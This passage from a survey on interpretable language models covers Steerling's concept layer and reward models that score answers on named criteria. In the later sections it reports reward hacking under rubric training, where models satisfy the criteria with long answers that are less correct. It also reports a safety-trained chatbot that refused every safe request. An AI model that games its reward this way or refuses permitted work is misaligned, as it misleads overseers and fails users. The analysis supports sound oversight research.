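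In the main result, known and discovered concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the logits, and the remainder accounts for 12.4%. Madsen and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the known concepts, the only ones with names from the start. The percentage is also based on absolute sizes, so contributions that cancel each other out still count. If the known concepts contribute 5 to a logit, the discovered ones −5 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the final logit equals the remainder.

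### How much passes outside the names

The remainder matters more than Guide Labs' descriptions suggest. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* says that the concept module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", and the company's software page calls the remainder a "small correction term". But in the company's own experiment, a billion-parameter model trained without the remainder scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely of four continuations, while a model with it scored 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so training without the remainder lost nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder for this reason. They don't report what happens when they remove it, or the discovered concepts, from the finished model.

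They also don't report whether a classifier could predict the named concepts from the other two parts. Their independence score fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the final stage, which means the known and discovered parts became less linearly correlated. But like Sun and colleagues' linear classifier, this score can't detect every code, and it doesn't measure extra information within an individual named value.

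The reported concept-detection error of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every concept is absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage in its test. A model that ignored the text and gave each of the 33,732 concepts a probability of 8/33,732 would have an average error of about 0.0022, using natural logarithms. Accuracy on the concepts that are present would be more informative.

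Madsen and colleagues also did not compare their concepts with random or shuffled ones. They trained several other billion-parameter models to test design choices, so they could have trained one on shuffled passage labels.

The human study tested the concept library rather than Steerling itself. People saw words unusually common in passages with a given label, and found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by people scored 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.08 to 2.72. The automatic names describe the labelled text well. The 3.77 score is closer to a test of the model, but a language model assigned it, and it covers only the words a concept promotes, not when the concept becomes active.

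Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six ordinary models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer on the same data, and concluded that it reduces performance slightly, by an amount that doesn't grow with scale. They tested the design with the remainder, so their result doesn't show that a model restricted to named concepts would perform as well.

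### Steering compared with asking

Steering Steerling towards a concept means adding the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers before the concept module. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

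| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the final training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the final training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. Even after the final stage, steering's combined score only matched that of prompting the earlier model. Madsen and colleagues give no prompting result for the later model. An overseer may still prefer steering when a prompt is unreliable, but these tests don't measure that.

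Before the final training stage, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the corresponding vectors. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had not encountered such additions during training. They therefore trained it to activate an added concept and to write words associated with it. The later success is evidence that the model learned to respond to added vectors, but not that it uses the same concepts in the same way when no vector is added.

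*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares control in several interpretable language models. It marks Steerling's results separately because the researchers changed earlier layers in Steerling, but only the concept values in the other models. Changing earlier layers can also affect the discovered concepts and the remainder. To suppress a concept, Steerling also lowers the logits of words associated with it, which would make those words less likely even if the concept had played no part in choosing them.

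### Do the named concepts cause the output?

A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The technical report in effect answers this objection. The concepts are part of the sum that produces each logit, so their contributions are exact, whereas a probe only finds information that the model may never use. Madsen and colleagues accept that a concept's name can still be incomplete. In their example, a value called "sports" also contains information about gender, so its calculated effect is right even though its description is not.

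The exact sum doesn't fully answer the objection, because the remainder is whatever the other two parts leave out. Suppose the logit for "flour" is 3.5, with 2 from "baking", 1 from other concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. If the concept layer had failed to detect baking, the remainder would have contributed 2.5 and the logit would still have been 3.5. The model would write the same word, but the explanation would be different. Training randomly drops some of the remainder, which encourages the model to use its concepts, but in normal use the three parts still add up to the original hidden state. An overseer who changes a concept value must therefore keep the remainder fixed, because a recomputed remainder would cancel the change.

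*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an independent study that used Steerling-8B, concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct a language model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. The paper describes Steerling's concepts as a medical atlas, but only about 8% of them are medical, so a medical error may depend on a distinction that the model has no named concept for.

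## Reward models that score answers on named criteria

A concept layer is part of the finished language model. Named criteria can also enter earlier, through the reward model that guides its training. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score R:

probability that people prefer answer 1 = σ(R₁ − R₂)

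If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, for example, the reward model predicts an 88% probability that people prefer it. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This reinforces anything that raises the score, whether or not people value it.

A single score doesn't show which features of an answer earned it, so researchers have to find out by experiment. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and Kirk (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Models trained for similar purposes gave substantially different scores, and the models overvalued common tokens.

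### Three criteria and two answers

A reward model can instead score several named criteria and combine the scores. Suppose a patient asks whether antibiotics help with a cold. Answer A is long and friendly but cites a study that doesn't exist. Answer B is short and accurate.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
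| Honesty | 4 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Clarity | 8 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the first weights, A scores 7.3 and B scores 6.8. Moving 0.1 of the weight from helpfulness to honesty changes the scores to 6.8 for A and 7.0 for B, so B wins. An overseer can see why A won and what would change the result, as long as the honesty score really measures honesty.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, built such a model in four steps:

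1. The researchers chose 13 criteria, including helpfulness, factuality and readability, and added the length of the answer.
2. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 on one criterion at a time.
3. The researchers rescaled each criterion to have the same average and spread.
4. Logistic regression learned one weight per criterion from 20,000 pairs of answers with known preferences. The reward is the weighted sum.

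The baseline was a single-score model trained on the same data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter language model that scored the criteria. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared that pick with a random one of the 16. On conversations with an assistant, the criteria-based model's pick won 74.2% of the time and the single-score model's pick won 58.8%. On questions from online forums, the rates were 58.0% and 56.4%, too close to show which model was better.

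Most of the gain didn't come from dividing the judgement into parts. A version with helpfulness as its only criterion achieved about three-quarters of the improvement, winning 70.7% of the time on the assistant conversations. The criteria-based design also held up better when Go and colleagues treated a separate reward model as the truth and selected from up to 256 answers. As selection became stricter, its scores followed the true ones more closely than the single-score model's did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.67.

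### Adding written rules to an ordinary score

OpenAI used named criteria to control when a chatbot refuses a request. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers wrote yes/no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", and rules for ranking answers by them. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above compliance.
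2. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to refine its instructions.
3. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers of different quality, which the rules put in order.
4. Training chose weights that made each better answer outscore each worse one by at least 1 point, using the loss max(0, 1 + worse score − better score).

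The total reward is

ordinary reward score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

where each p is the probability of a statement and each w is its weight. The ordinary score came from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Human evaluators compared three versions of the chatbot:

| Reward used in training | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusals | Combined (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
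| Ordinary score, with human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary score plus written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules gave the best balance, though only slightly better than the first version. They also depend on a capable grader. The largest grader marked 93.6% of the statements correctly, while the smallest marked only 43.8% correctly.

Like the residual channel in an image classifier, the ordinary score lets information outside the named criteria affect the total. A rule with a small weight can still be important, because the ordinary score may already cover it. For example, the rule against judgmental language needs little weight if the ordinary score already penalises such language.

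### Weights and criteria that change with the prompt

Fixed weights make each criterion count as much for a maths problem as for a dangerous request. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which scores answers on 19 criteria and uses a small network to choose the weights for each prompt. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better answer higher, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the single-score model it was built on scored 83.6. ArmoRM also learned from eight sets of ratings and ten sets of comparisons, so the gain may not come from naming the criteria. Each criterion score is a weighted sum of features that the single-score model had learned for predicting overall preference, so overall preference probably affects all 19 scores.

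Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for not testing its individual criteria. Their reward model is a concept bottleneck with ten concepts and weights that depend on the prompt. They measured concept accuracy and developed a way to choose the most informative concept labels, which raised accuracy faster than choosing labels at random. But GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. They also trained concepts and preferences jointly, the method that leaked most in the knee classifiers. When they used language models that had probably already seen the preference data, the concepts were strongly correlated and concept labels brought no improvement. They regard this as a possible sign of leakage.

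Rubric-based rewards use different criteria for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A second model judges answers against these criteria. The researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

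On 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, models trained with rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for models trained with a judge's single rating. Models trained with a single rating that compared the answer with a reference answer scored 31.7%, so the reference answer accounted for much of the gain.

The 35.9% also came from the less readable of two designs. The judge sees the rubric but gives one overall rating, so an overseer can read the criteria but can't calculate how each one affected the rating. Across the study's tests, this design did better overall than the other, which adds up separate verdicts with fixed weights.

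### Length inside the criterion scores

Wang and colleagues imagine a reward that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length, and argue that breaking it down by criterion would expose the problem. This works only if length has its own entry. If length instead raises the helpfulness score, the whole reward appears under helpfulness. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's criteria were "highly correlated with verbosity".

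In the antibiotics example, suppose the scorer gives A 2 extra points for honesty because it is longer. With the second weights, A scores 7.6 and beats B's 7.0. Raising the weight on honesty had put B ahead, but that weight now also rewards length.

ArmoRM's correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each criterion:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

The researchers choose λ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. If the original score and the verbosity score have the same spread and a Pearson correlation of 0.6, λ is 0.6. The correction also removes credit for useful detail, and the correlation may return when training produces answers unlike those in the reference data.

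Single-score models have length biases too, some favouring wordy answers and others concise ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models chose correct solutions to school maths problems over incorrect ones. DeBERTa, an older model, did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so 56.2% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 81.2% when it was concise. A correction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's score on wordy solutions to 75.5%, but reduced both of DeBERTa's scores to about 46%, which is no better than guessing.

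Human ratings wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities people perceived in AI answers with measurable features of the text. Longer answers seemed more factual, with an association of 0.09 after allowing for other features, compared with 0.01 for information density. These effects are small, but training can amplify a consistent reward for length.

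### Overall impressions

A scorer who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Suppose true helpfulness and true honesty are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the scorer adds the same overall impression, which has a variance of 0.5, to both scores, the correlation between the scores becomes 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for the halo effect in 12 language models that graded student essays on several qualities. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect. The study found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in the models than in trained human graders. Many reward designs use the same kind of judge, although the study tested essay graders rather than reward models.

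*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges each criterion separately in its main method for this reason. But in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) and *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge marks all the criteria in one call during training.

Go and colleagues scored each criterion separately, but most of the scores were still positively correlated. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because good answers often have several virtues and criteria such as "readability" and "easy to understand" overlap. The interconcept leakage score for image classifiers subtracts the real correlation, but calculating it requires true values, which are hard to obtain for honesty.

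Judges also disagree about individual criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), two language models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.53.

### What a learned weight means

Go and colleagues fitted their weights twice to the same assistant conversations, once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5, a smaller model:

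| Criterion | Weight with GPT-3.5 scores | Weight with Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Takes context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |

"Enough detail" and factuality were stable, but readability changed from an advantage to a disadvantage. The human preferences were the same, so the table can't be a list of what people value.

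A criterion can get a negative weight because it stands in for something else. Suppose a scorer's helpfulness rating equals real helpfulness plus polish, its readability rating equals polish, and people care only about real helpfulness. The best prediction of their preferences is then the helpfulness rating minus the readability rating, so readability gets a weight of −1 even though nobody dislikes readable answers. If an overseer took that weight for a mistake and set it to zero, the reward would favour polish. Go and colleagues don't test whether this explains their result, and chance may also have contributed.

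### Meeting the criteria and missing the aim

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways training on a rubric can go wrong. The judge may accept an answer that doesn't meet a criterion, or an answer may meet the criteria and still be bad.

One study measured judging errors by taking the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counting how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training in the medical domain. With a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

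A better judge did not solve the second problem. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers for 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on verifying facts or avoiding faults. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria also tended to be longer. These results could be explained by the rubrics leaving out important faults, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the rubrics to test this.

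*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Training on medical rubrics raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria from physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

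The researchers also edited the original model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% barely improved them, so length alone didn't explain the damage.

The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion in the group. Suppose three criteria share 30% of the weight equally. If their scores are simply added, meeting any one of them adds 10%. If they are grouped, meeting one adds 30% when the answer already meets the other two, and nothing otherwise. Each group also has a clause that cancels its credit if the answer has a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care.

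This raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost points, so the method of combining them matters. But the full remedy recovered less than 40% of the loss, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for some of the rest. The problem also varies by subject. For dialogue and writing, two judges without rubrics preferred the answers of the model trained with the ordinary sum.

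Other remedies change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and weights during training in response to the model's errors. Revision can close loopholes, but the final criteria may differ from the ones a person approved at the start.

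### Whether people find more errors

No study appears to have given one group of people the criterion scores and another group only the total, then compared how many errors or biases they found. Go and colleagues argue that separate scores are easier for an overseer to inspect, but they support this with examples rather than a test with people. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to explain another model's reward scores and find its biases, but doesn't test human readers either. The nearest evidence comes from the email and bird classifiers described earlier, where people who could see and change the concepts left most of the wrong values unchanged.

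OpenAI's experience suggests that written rules at least make known errors easier to fix. The first chatbot that Mu and colleagues trained with human safety ratings refused every safe request in their evaluation. They traced this to a shortage of low-rated refusals in the data, and had to replace some answers and retrain. A written rule penalises such a refusal directly. But the researchers noticed the fault in the chatbot's behaviour, not in its reward scores, so the episode doesn't show that separate scores for each criterion would have revealed it sooner.
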